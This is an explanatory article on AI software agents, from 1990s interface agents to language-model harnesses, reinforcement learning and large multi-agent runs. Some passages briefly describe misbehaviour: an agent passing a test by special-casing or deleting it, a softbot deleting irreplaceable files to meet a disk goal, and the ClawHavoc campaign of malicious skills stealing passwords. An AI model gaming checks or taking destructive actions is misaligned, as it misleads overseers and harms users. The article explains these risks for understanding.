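# AI software agents: how they extend narrow systems across tasks, and whether they can be broadly useful before human-level intelligence

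## What software agents are for, and what the doubt about them says

An AI software agent is a program that pursues a goal someone gives it over several steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to the results. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Researchers were already building such programs in the 1980s, and the word "agent" became fashionable around 1994, as the World Wide Web spread. Most current agents use a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, to choose their steps.

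Some expect software agents to bring wide benefits long before machines can reason as generally as people do. Others think that without such reasoning, agents will fail too often for anyone to trust them with real work. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an agent, what counts as useful, and where general reasoning begins.

### One trip, four kinds of software

Suppose a traveller in a town outside London wants three nights in Boston in May and has £1,200 to spend on flights and hotel together.

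A narrow system is software that does one kind of task well and cannot do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. For example, a program that predicts air fares may forecast next week's price for a London to Boston flight better than any human travel agent, but it cannot look for a hotel, and its forecast does not account for the traveller's budget.

A chatbot answers messages. It can suggest a sensible itinerary with plausible prices, but the traveller still has to look up the flights, compare the hotels and pay for the bookings.

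A workflow acts in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. It might search for flights, choose the cheapest, search for hotels near the centre, add up the bill and send it to the traveller for approval. Some of those steps may use a language model. If the total is over budget, or the cheapest flight lands after the last train, the workflow can respond only in ways the programmer planned for.

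An agent receives the goal and the budget. When the total comes to £1,260, it can try leaving a day earlier, look at flights into Providence, or find a cheaper hotel and then search flights again with new dates. No programmer set the order of these steps. The same freedom lets it pay for a non-refundable room before checking that the flight still has seats.

Agents and workflows differ by degree, since a programmer can leave one choice open or all of them. An agent can also use narrow systems as tools. It might consult the fare predictor, then a map service, then a payment system. Each tool stays narrow, but the agent carries the work from one to the next, which is the main reason to expect agents to be broadly useful without being broadly intelligent.

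### The agents of the 1990s

The standard definition of an agent in this period came from a survey, *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995). It required four properties: autonomy (the agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions), social ability (it communicates with other agents or people), reactivity (it notices changes around it and responds in time) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal). Wooldridge and Jennings gave the example of an assistant that sees an e-mail accepting its owner's conference paper and, without prompting, looks up the cheapest and most convenient ways to travel to the conference. They were careful not to promise such a system soon.

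Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted an assistant that would learn its job by watching its user. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built two prototypes, one for sorting e-mail and one for handling meeting invitations. The mail agent stored each message as a list of features (sender, recipients, words in the subject line, whether the user had replied) together with what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for the most similar past ones, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. It then predicted the action that those neighbours best supported and worked out how confident it should be:

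confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/N

N is the number of neighbours the agent consults, for instance five. n₁ is the number of those neighbours within a set distance in which the user took the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest such case. n₂ and d₂ are the same for cases in which the user did something else. A negative result counts as zero.

In an invented example, all five neighbours are close. The user archived four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and answered the fifth, at 0.6. Confidence in archiving is then 1 − (0.2/4)/0.6, or about 0.92. If the user had archived three, the nearest at 0.3, and answered two, the nearest at 0.4, confidence would fall to 0.5.

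The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record for the user to inspect. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent in the example would archive the first message itself and propose archiving the second. Users could set higher thresholds for actions that were hard to undo.

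Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and their confidence was low in almost all the cases they got wrong. The second result matters more for delegation, because an agent can leave decisions to a person when its confidence is low. Simulated users are more consistent than real ones, though, and Maes and Kozierok expected learning to take longer in a real office.

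Maes set out a larger programme in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, lists further prototypes for filtering news and choosing books or music, and includes the claim that the range of tasks was "virtually unlimited". That claim seems to be about the method. A laboratory could use it to build an agent for almost any repetitive task, but each agent would do only the task it was built for.

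Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland preferred direct manipulation to delegating tasks to agents. In direct manipulation, people act on visible objects and see the effect at once, as when they narrow a display of films by dragging sliders. He debated the question with Maes at two conferences (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). His main concern was that people will take responsibility for what a system does only if they can predict and control it. He argued that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation whose behaviour they cannot predict.

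Maes replied that the Web was too large and changeable, and its new users too untrained, for anyone to control everything by hand. She added that people do not want to do some jobs themselves, and said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a student tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

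A questioner asked about medical systems and cockpits, where errors matter more. Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen problems in which a mistake does little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Two years earlier, in 1995 remarks collected by Elon University, she had said that agents would always make mistakes and that anyone who delegates, whether to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy.

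By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes held similar views. Both wanted users to understand what an agent was doing, and Maes also wanted them to be able to bypass it. Shneiderman's worry about responsibility has lasted, partly because it does not depend on how clever the agent is.

### Why they stayed narrow

Maes and Kozierok stated two conditions for their method to work. Users had to repeat themselves, or there would be no pattern to learn, and their habits had to differ from one another's, or a programmer might do better to write one set of rules for everybody. A trip to Boston that someone takes once in ten years fails the first condition, and even ten thousand stored e-mails would have taught an agent nothing about hotels. The researchers also did a good deal by hand, choosing the features and writing the mail and calendar programs from scratch so that the agents could connect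 to them.

A group at the University of Washington tried to get breadth by planning. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a "softbot", or software robot, that took a goal written in logic and searched a library of descriptions of internet services. Each description listed what a service needed and what it achieved. To find a researcher's e-mail address, for example, the softbot might use a directory called netfind. Netfind needed the person's institution or city, so the softbot first searched for a technical report that would reveal the institution. If one route failed, it tried another. Etzioni and Weld contrasted this with ordinary scripts, whose sequence a programmer sets in advance. Today's distinction between agents and workflows is much the same.

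The softbot was far more flexible than a mail sorter, but whenever a new service appeared, someone had to write a logical model of it and rules to guide the search. The agent's range could grow only as fast as people wrote these models and rules, though Etzioni and Weld were looking into ways to learn some of them automatically.

By 1999 some researchers were openly disappointed in software agents. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu of British Telecommunications' laboratories reviewed five years of work and called their assessment of progress on systems of cooperating agents "a rather gloomy one". Their test case was a trip from a town outside London to the American East Coast. A software travel agent would have to discover which services exist, share a language with them, agree with them on what terms mean, access old airline databases not designed for the purpose,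 plan the journey, and then watch for strikes and bad weather.

Nwana and Ndumu were also critical of personal assistants. They thought the ambition to build an agent that watches the user work had given way to programs that match films and CDs to a stored profile. Virtually no system could handle a request such as compiling a report on six competitors' financial results for under £400 in access fees. Wooldridge and Jennings had cited a consultancy's forecast that the industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000, but a year before that date Nwana and Ndumu could not tell who was making money from agents, or how.

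In their review, Nwana and Ndumu put much more weight on the problem of meaning than on weak planning. They thought researchers were handling reasoning and coordination adequately by borrowing from established AI. But a phrase like "first leg" is clear to anyone who knows the subject is travel and obscure to a program without that context, and every pair of systems needed an agreed vocabulary before they could work together. The problem may have been a lack of standards, which engineers could have supplied with patience. It may equally have been a lack of intelligence, since a human secretary can cope with an unfamiliar timetable without an agreed vocabulary. The failures of the 1990s therefore do not settle whether agents need human-level reasoning, but they do suggest that agents needed some general ability to read and interpret, a good part of which language models have since supplied.

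### Where "higher intelligence" begins

Sceptics usually take higher intelligence to mean human-level general intelligence, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI could do most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a capable person. Researchers agree on this rough idea but disagree about exactly what qualifies.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines human-level intelligence as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep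 learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, including social cognition and a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report a profile across the ten. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends partly on the software around it. This matters a great deal for agents, because the same model could reach human level or fall short of it depending on the software it is given.

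OpenAI has used an economic definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which AI policy researcher Helen Toner includes in a list of rival definitions.

Some critics reject measuring AI against humans at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is itself not general in any meaningful way, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. A system that matched the average adult at everything might therefore still fall short of what most jobs require.

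The doubt that agents can be broadly useful before AGI means different things under different definitions of AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, a system that could replace people across most paid work would already be AGI, so no such system could arrive before AGI. Under a cognitive definition, the question is open to evidence. An agent might do a great deal of paid work while failing a memory test that most adults pass, or it might pass every test and still be poor at acting alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of definition leaves out autonomous action and does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. Burnell and colleagues come closest to stating the doubt in testable form. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Because this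 covers only some tasks, an agent with such a weakness could still be very useful.

### Three levels of usefulness, and the doubt at each

Usefulness also comes in degrees, and a practical way to distinguish them is by when a person reviews the work. With checked help, the agent proposes a flight and the traveller accepts or refuses it before anything else happens. With a delegated task, the traveller hands over the whole trip and inspects the finished itinerary. An unattended worker runs a company's travel for a year, and nobody looks at most of the bookings. Maes's two thresholds already separated the first two degrees on a small scale, since her agents either suggested an action or took it and left a record. Kasbah's agents worked alone for weeks, but only on a single sale with a price floor, which is much narrower than a whole job.

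When a person checks an agent's suggestions, the doubt is whether the help is worth having, because reading suggestions takes time and bad ones are a nuisance. Few people deny that a program of modest intelligence can make good suggestions. Nwana and Ndumu cited Microsoft's animated paper clip, which they found annoying most of the time. They also quoted a 1994 remark by researchers working on a calendar assistant, who said nobody had yet shown that such learning significantly reduced users' workload. In 1999 Nwana and Ndumu considered the question still open. Answering it requires measuring whether people finish sooner or do better work, once the checking is included.

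Delegating a task raises the doubt about intelligence directly, because the agent must decide many small questions that the person never thought to mention. Etzioni and Weld gave the example of a user asking their softbot to bring disk use below 90%. It could meet that goal with a logically sound plan that deletes irreplaceable files. A human assistant would see at once that the user did not want that, and sceptics think such judgement takes a wide understanding of people and their affairs. They add that an early mistake can go unnoticed in a finished product that looks fine. How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. A traveller can confirm the dates and total of a booking in a minute, but a firm that receives a long market report may have to redo part of the research to know whether to believe it. Agents that regularly finish whole projects to a standard that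 clients accept would refute the doubt for that kind of project, but would not show that they can be left to do a job unsupervised.

The doubt is strongest for the unattended worker, the level at which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's picture of an agent as an employee belongs. Over a year, an airline may collapse, the travel policy may change, and a manager may ask for an exception that no rule covers. The agent has to detect when something is unusual, recall what it learned in March when the same problem returns in October, and stop and ask when necessary. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is the sort of gap sceptics have in mind, though an outside store of notes might fill part of it. Mistakes also do more harm at this level, because the agent can repeat an unnoticed one across hundreds of bookings. Shneiderman's question becomes harder to answer too, since a person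 who never looks at the work will find it difficult to take responsibility for it.

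## How a language model is made into an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), its practical use is limited because it has no lasting memory, cannot perceive or act on anything outside the conversation, and has no knowledge from after its training. Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called the harness, which carries out the model's requests, returns the results, stores its notes and limits what it may do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that keeps the agent running, and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Many engineers use the two words interchangeably.

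### The loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle of planning, acting and observing. Reid and colleagues use this cycle to distinguish agents from workflows.

The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions about the agent's job and its limits, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's goal. This text goes into the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The model then writes a continuation, often with some reasoning about what to do next. If it needs something from outside, it ends the continuation with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or open a page.

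The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness checks each request against its rules and, for risky actions, may wait for a person to approve. It then carries out the action and adds the output, including any error messages, to the context window. The model receives the whole text again and writes its next request. It retains nothing between these calls, so the agent can track its progress only through that text.

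The cycle normally ends when the model writes a message with no tool call. This leaves the model to determine whether the job is done, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers using one of the company's newest models, includes a section on turns that end before the work is finished. An agent can also repeat steps without making progress, so most harnesses also limit steps, time or spending.

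### A failing test

Programmers write tests, which are small programs that check whether a larger one gives the right answer. Suppose a hotel-booking site has 42 tests, one of them is failing, and its owner asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent has tools for running commands, searching files and editing them. An invented but typical run might go like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result that the harness returns |
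|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run all the tests | 41 pass, 1 fails: 30 April to 3 May should be 3 nights, but the program counts 4 |
| 2 | Search the project for the code that counts nights | One match |
| 3 | Open that file | The code subtracts one day of the month from the other and adds 31 if the answer is negative |
| 4 | Change 31 to 30 | File saved |
| 5 | Run all the tests | The April test passes, but 30 May to 2 June should be 3 nights and the program now counts 2 |
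| 6 | Subtract full calendar dates instead | File saved |
| 7 | Run all the tests | 42 pass |
| 8 | None: the model writes a short report | The harness stops |

The mistake is in step 4. April has 30 days, so the change looks right and fixes the failing test, but it breaks every stay that runs past the end of a 31-day month. The agent corrected the error only because the test output from step 5 entered the context window and made a different continuation more likely. Without a test for May, the agent would probably have stopped after step 5 and reported success. An agent's ability to correct itself therefore depends heavily on whether its environment reveals its mistakes.

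Qi and colleagues express the cycle as a series of functions. At step t the agent has an observation xₜ, a memory mₜ and a goal g, and then:

- cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ) picks out whatever in memory bears on the observation
- rₜ = R(xₜ, cₜ) is the reasoning about it
- plan = P(g, rₜ, cₜ) sets out one or more actions
- uₜ ~ π(plan, rₜ, cₜ) selects the next action
- oₜ ~ T(uₜ) is the result that the tool returns
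- mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ) adds the step to memory, where hₜ stands for xₜ, uₜ and oₜ together

Between steps 5 and 6, the observation is the failure in May, the retrieved context includes the earlier edit, and the action is the switch to full dates. In a typical coding agent, a single model call carries out R, P and π. The sign ~ means that the agent samples from possible outcomes with different probabilities, so the same agent may act differently on a second attempt, and may succeed once and fail the next time.

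### What each part adds

The agent repaired date errors in hotel bookings using three general tools, without a program written for that task. Since 2022, agents have become able to handle a wider range of tasks mostly because developers have given models more such tools and trained them to use the tools well.

**Function calling** gives the model a dependable way to act. In early agents, the model wrote its intended action in prose, and the harness searched the reply for a phrase in the agreed format, so a misplaced bracket could stop the run. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to use a stricter method. The developer supplies each tool's name, a description in plain English and a list of fields, and the model returns the fields filled in. For a flight search, the fields might be the two airports and the date. A language model can often manage with a paragraph of English about a service,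 whereas the softbot needed a logical model of each one.

Someone still has to connect each agent to each service. With ten agents and fifty services, that could mean 500 connectors. The **Model Context Protocol** (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, reduces this to about sixty, because each agent and service needs to support the standard only once. A service that supports MCP sends any connecting agent a list of its tools with descriptions, which the harness copies into the context window. MCP fixes the format of the exchange, and the model interprets the words, so the two sides can often do without the agreed vocabulary that Nwana and Ndumu had in mind.

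A lot of software, including many old company databases, has no interface that other programs can use. An agent can still operate it through **screen control**. The harness sends a screenshot to a model that can process images as well as text, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point or some text to type. The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. This is slower than a direct tool call, and a click can land on the wrong button, but in principle it lets an agent use any program that a person can operate with a mouse and keyboard.

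Long jobs run into the limit of the context window. A harness can summarize the older text, and an agent can keep **notes and memory files** on what it has tried and what remains, to read at the start of the next session. Notes partly make up for the model's lack of lasting memory, but they help only if the agent records the right thing and looks it up at the right time. The model itself does not change, whereas a human clerk who has handled a hundred refunds has usually become better at them without writing anything down.

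In *SoK*, a review of about 65 papers, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that an agent that has fixed a certain kind of bug a hundred times will approach the next one as if it were new. Their remedy is the **skill**, a stored procedure that an agent can call on whenever a suitable task comes up. They define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), where C tests whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal, π is the procedure (written instructions, code or a mixture), T tests whether the procedure has finished, and R is the name and form by which the agent calls it. A skill for monthly expense reports, for example, might apply whenever someone uploads receipts, tell the agent how to sort them and which totals to compare, and end when the totals agree. A skill arranges many operations, whereas a tool performs only one. It also differs from notes, which mostly record what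 happened rather than how to do something.

Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark from February 2026, skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points, because they recorded rules that were wrong or too specific. Changing 31 to 30 in the hotel program would be an example of such a rule. A smaller model with good skills could also outperform a larger model without any. Much of the benefit thus came from people writing down what they knew, much as they did in the 1990s, although the instructions can now be in ordinary language. Borrowed skills can also be malicious. In a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc, attackers placed nearly 1,200 such skills in a large online marketplace and used them to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

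**Sub-agents** are another way to deal with the context window. The main agent hands part of the job to a second copy of the model, which starts with an empty context and returns a short report. A sub-agent might read two hundred files and send back the names of the three that matter, so the main agent doesn't have to read the other 197. Several sub-agents can also work at once. Qi and colleagues say that one agent with many duties tends to accumulate conflicting instructions, and that splitting up the roles avoids this. But they warn that a false statement from one agent can spread through the others until its source is hard to find.

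A **critic agent** reviews another agent's work. A model checking its own answer still has its earlier reasoning in its context and tends to continue along the same lines. A critic with a fresh context sees only the task and the result, so it may notice an error such as a rule that assumes every month has 30 days. However, two copies of the same model miss many of the same errors, and a critic can be confidently wrong. A mechanical check, such as a test, is usually more reliable where one exists.

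### A model in charge of narrow systems

Language models first became agents through prompting alone. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues showed a model one or two examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions, and the model continued the pattern. To answer a question, it might reason that it needed a person's birthplace, search Wikipedia, read the result and then decide what to look up next. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained specifically for that setting. In a simulated online shop, it was 10 points higher. This was good evidence that a general model could take on a new kind of task with very little preparation, although the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

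Two projects of early 2023 used a language model to direct separate narrow systems. Schick and colleagues at Meta taught a fairly small model to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Their *Toolformer* needed only a handful of human-written examples for each tool. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept a call if its result made the following words easier to predict:

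L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it sees the call and its result, L⁻ is its error without that help, and τ is a threshold. In a sentence that mentions "18 of the hotel's 72 rooms, or 25%", a calculator call just before "25%" would pass the test. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in. Toolformer learned when to call a tool, but it lacked a full loop because it could not feed one tool's result into another or try again after a poor search.

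*HuggingGPT*, by Shen and colleagues, used ChatGPT to coordinate the many specialised models that developers share on the Hugging Face website. ChatGPT divided a request into tasks, chose a model for each from its written description, and summarised the results once the models had run. For example, a user could supply a photograph of a boy and ask for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose, with a spoken description. The system could then use one model to detect the boy's pose, another to draw the girl, a third to caption the picture and a fourth to read the caption aloud.

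This is the most literal way of extending narrow systems across tasks. A new specialist model can be added by writing a description of it, without retraining the model in charge. The design's weakness is that information can be lost when one model passes its results to another. ChatGPT at that time worked only with text, so it relied on another model's description of a picture, and if the caption left out the book, later steps could not recover it. The range of tasks the system could handle also depended on which specialist models existed.

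AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, introduced agents to a wide public. A user typed in a goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote its own list of tasks, searched the web, saved files and revised the list as it went. It attracted enormous interest but finished little of substance, often repeating searches or drifting from the goal. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents of this generation were fragile because they did not recover from errors, so a wrongly formatted action, a missing result or a failed tool call could throw the entire run off course. AutoGPT had the loop, tools and a form of memory, but its model had learned to continue text and hold a conversation, and had little practice at acting over many steps.

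### A model trained on the whole task

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to give models that practice. A model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For agents, each attempt is a whole run of tool calls and results, and the score comes from checking the outcome. Reid and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and give it much of the credit for the abilities of the agents that companies now use.

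In plain terms, the developer collects a large number of tasks whose results a program can check, such as broken software with tests that pass only after a proper repair. The model attempts the same task several times, and because its choices are partly random, the attempts differ. In one common method, each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, and the developer computes how much better it did than the average:

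Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward r̄ is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Many versions also divide A by the spread of the rewards. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make what the model wrote in the successful attempts slightly more probable and what it wrote in the failed ones slightly less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time.

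Nobody has to show the model the right steps. The run in the table would earn full marks despite the error in step 4 because all the tests passed in the end, so the training also reinforces rerunning the tests and reconsidering after a bad result. Qi and colleagues note that reward alone led DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to start checking its own work and abandoning unpromising lines of reasoning. This kind of training is probably a large part of why current agents recover from the kind of mishap that derailed AutoGPT.

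The reward is only as reliable as the check. An agent could pass the April test by adding a special case for that date, or by deleting the test, and training would then reinforce cheating. Developers try to prevent this by keeping some tests out of the agent's reach. The need for a check also affects which tasks agents learn to do well. According to Reid and colleagues, software is an exceptionally favourable field because programs can verify the output and errors appear quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the result, and for a long-range plan, nobody may be able to tell whether a better one existed.

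This approach puts much more of the ability into one model than HuggingGPT does. The model can look at the picture itself, and if it lacks a tool for an odd file format, it can write one. But adding an ability may require an expensive round of training, whereas HuggingGPT could be extended by listing another specialist model. People disagree about how much practice on software helps with other kinds of work. The two designs are easy to combine, and trained agents still use narrow systems for tasks such as looking up flight prices and doing exact arithmetic, where a specialised program is cheaper and more dependable than a language model.

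Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, most of all in software. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by screenshot and click, and in January 2025 OpenAI followed with Operator, which used a web browser for the user. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also arrived in 2025. They work directly in a programmer's files and run the tests themselves, much as in the table. In 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular for more general work. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the prototype for a new type of system, in which the agent has a lasting workspace of files, browser, permissions, logs and skills, and checks the final state of that workspace before it declares a task complete. They attribute the improvement to both better models and better surroundings.

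### A thousand agents at once

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 along with two demonstrations of the range of tasks the same parts can handle. In one, a team of agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours of work according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language, here Lean, in which a computer can check every step.

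Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes an 11-day effort in which dozens of agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents had some direction from a researcher and relied on Prove2Me, a platform designed for such projects. Early attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of each other's work.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the setup for the November run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers worked with general-purpose tools and no researcher to steer them. Each agent had a command line and a file editor on its own small virtual machine, without internet access. The agents had separate machines because a single shared one had run out of capacity at about a hundred agents. They submitted finished proofs to a common store, where an automatic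 grader checked them, and used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. A separate program screened each command before it ran. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going.

The Russian technology site iXBT described the run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The agents had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. In the first ten minutes the lead set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and completed work, and divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead put aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the helpers to the other ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. Later the helpers began to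 create and claim subtasks without waiting for orders. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. About 750 helpers worked on it, splitting it into 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They completed it after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The second team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens (the chunks of text in which developers measure a model's output) and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The newer model may not be the only reason for these gains, because the second team was also far larger and started with 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation, the necessary definitions and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Much of the hard thinking about how to divide the problem had already been done. The agents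 organised themselves well enough with an ordinary database to do without a special platform, which is better evidence of progress. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the roughly two billion tokens would cost a customer about $80,000, before any charge for input.

The mathematics was not new either. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported after the September run that the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job thought we had learned nothing about mathematics from it, only what formalisation could now do. A job of this size would once have seemed certain to fail as mistakes accumulated. The run matters to the study of agents because Lean, a thoroughly narrow system, rejected every faulty proof before other agents could build on it.

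The other demonstration had no such judge. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents that wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. If all of them were busy throughout, their combined running time was about 22 years. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program that manages the machine), drivers for disk, keyboard and network, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

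The same model also designed three electronic devices, including their circuit boards and cases. One was a handheld virtual pet. The manufacturer Diode made the boards, and all three devices worked without electrical changes. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the model also helped rewrite a software service in another programming language, and that the new version started about 26 times faster. No narrow system of the 1990s could have moved between such jobs, and HuggingGPT would have needed a specialist model for each.

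It is still hard to say how good the operating system is. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had released neither the code nor an installable copy, and had not said how much memory the system needs. A successful start shows that many parts work together on at least one laptop, but not whether the system is secure, whether it loses files after a month of use, or whether a human programmer could maintain it.

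## The view that agents can be broadly useful without human-level intelligence

A company's accounts department can settle thousands of disputes a year although nobody in it understands the whole business. People who expect agents to be broadly useful before machines match human intelligence reason from examples like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most valuable work divides into smaller parts.
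2. A system of limited ability can do each part.
3. Ordinary software or a modest language model can join the parts.
4. People or programs can check the results cheaply.

Where all four hold, an agent can do a job that none of its components could do alone. In *Can AI agents change the world without AGI?*, Jadav and Stephenson compare an agent with a new employee, who has general intelligence but still needs tools, training and an explanation of the firm's procedures. They argue that even an AGI would need these, so a firm gains little by waiting for one.

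Suppose a laundry bills a hotel £6,000 for 1,200 sets of linen at £5 each, and the hotel e-mails to say that only 1,000 sets arrived. The laundry could divide the dispute like this:

| Step | What can do it | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the e-mail as an invoice dispute | Small language model | Narrow |
| 2. Pick out the invoice number, the amount and the reason | Small language model | Narrow |
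| 3. Fetch the invoice, the contract and the signed delivery note | Ordinary software | Narrow |
| 4. Compare quantities and prices | Ordinary software | Narrow |
| 5. Decide who is right when the delivery note settles it | A written rule | Narrow |
| 6. Decide what to do when the records conflict or the complaint is unusual | A person or a large language model | Wide |
| 7. Write the reply | Small language model | Narrow |
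| 8. Check the sum, and ask a manager to approve any credit over £500 | Ordinary software and a manager | Narrow, plus a moment's judgement |
| 9. Issue the credit | Ordinary software | Narrow |

If the delivery note shows 1,000 sets, the hotel is right and the credit is 200 × £5 = £1,000, which a manager can approve at a glance. Only step 6 needs broad judgement. A firm that automated the other steps and gave step 6 to a clerk would save most of the work, as long as ordinary disputes far outnumber unusual ones and the system can tell them apart.

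### Broad ability from bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest version of the argument. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to what many researchers at the time pictured, a single agent that would improve itself until it could do everything. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

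His model case is a translation service, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Extensive knowledge of history and chemistry might improve its translations, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. A service can therefore draw on broad knowledge to do a narrow task, which makes such services more flexible than the narrow systems of the 1990s.

Drexler thought that single general agents offered "no compelling value" because customers want a car driven or a spacecraft designed, and no single service requires every ability. He also pointed out that organisations already divide labour to do things that no member could do alone. A chemist and a financial manager can train separately because their subjects barely overlap, and whoever coordinates them needs only a limited part of what each knows. A translation system from 2017 divided work in a similar way. One component sent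 pieces of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and the networks came to specialise during training although nobody had assigned them specialities.

Such a collection needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggested describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, called vectors, and training the descriptions so that each task lies close to the services that do it well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

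sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q describes the task and k describes a service. A result near 1 means a close match, and a result near 0 means the two have little in common. For example, if each description had only two numbers, a task at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 with a service at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with one at (1, 0), so the system would choose the first service. Real descriptions have tens to thousands of numbers. The method works at large scale, and Alibaba was already using it to recommend products from among billions.

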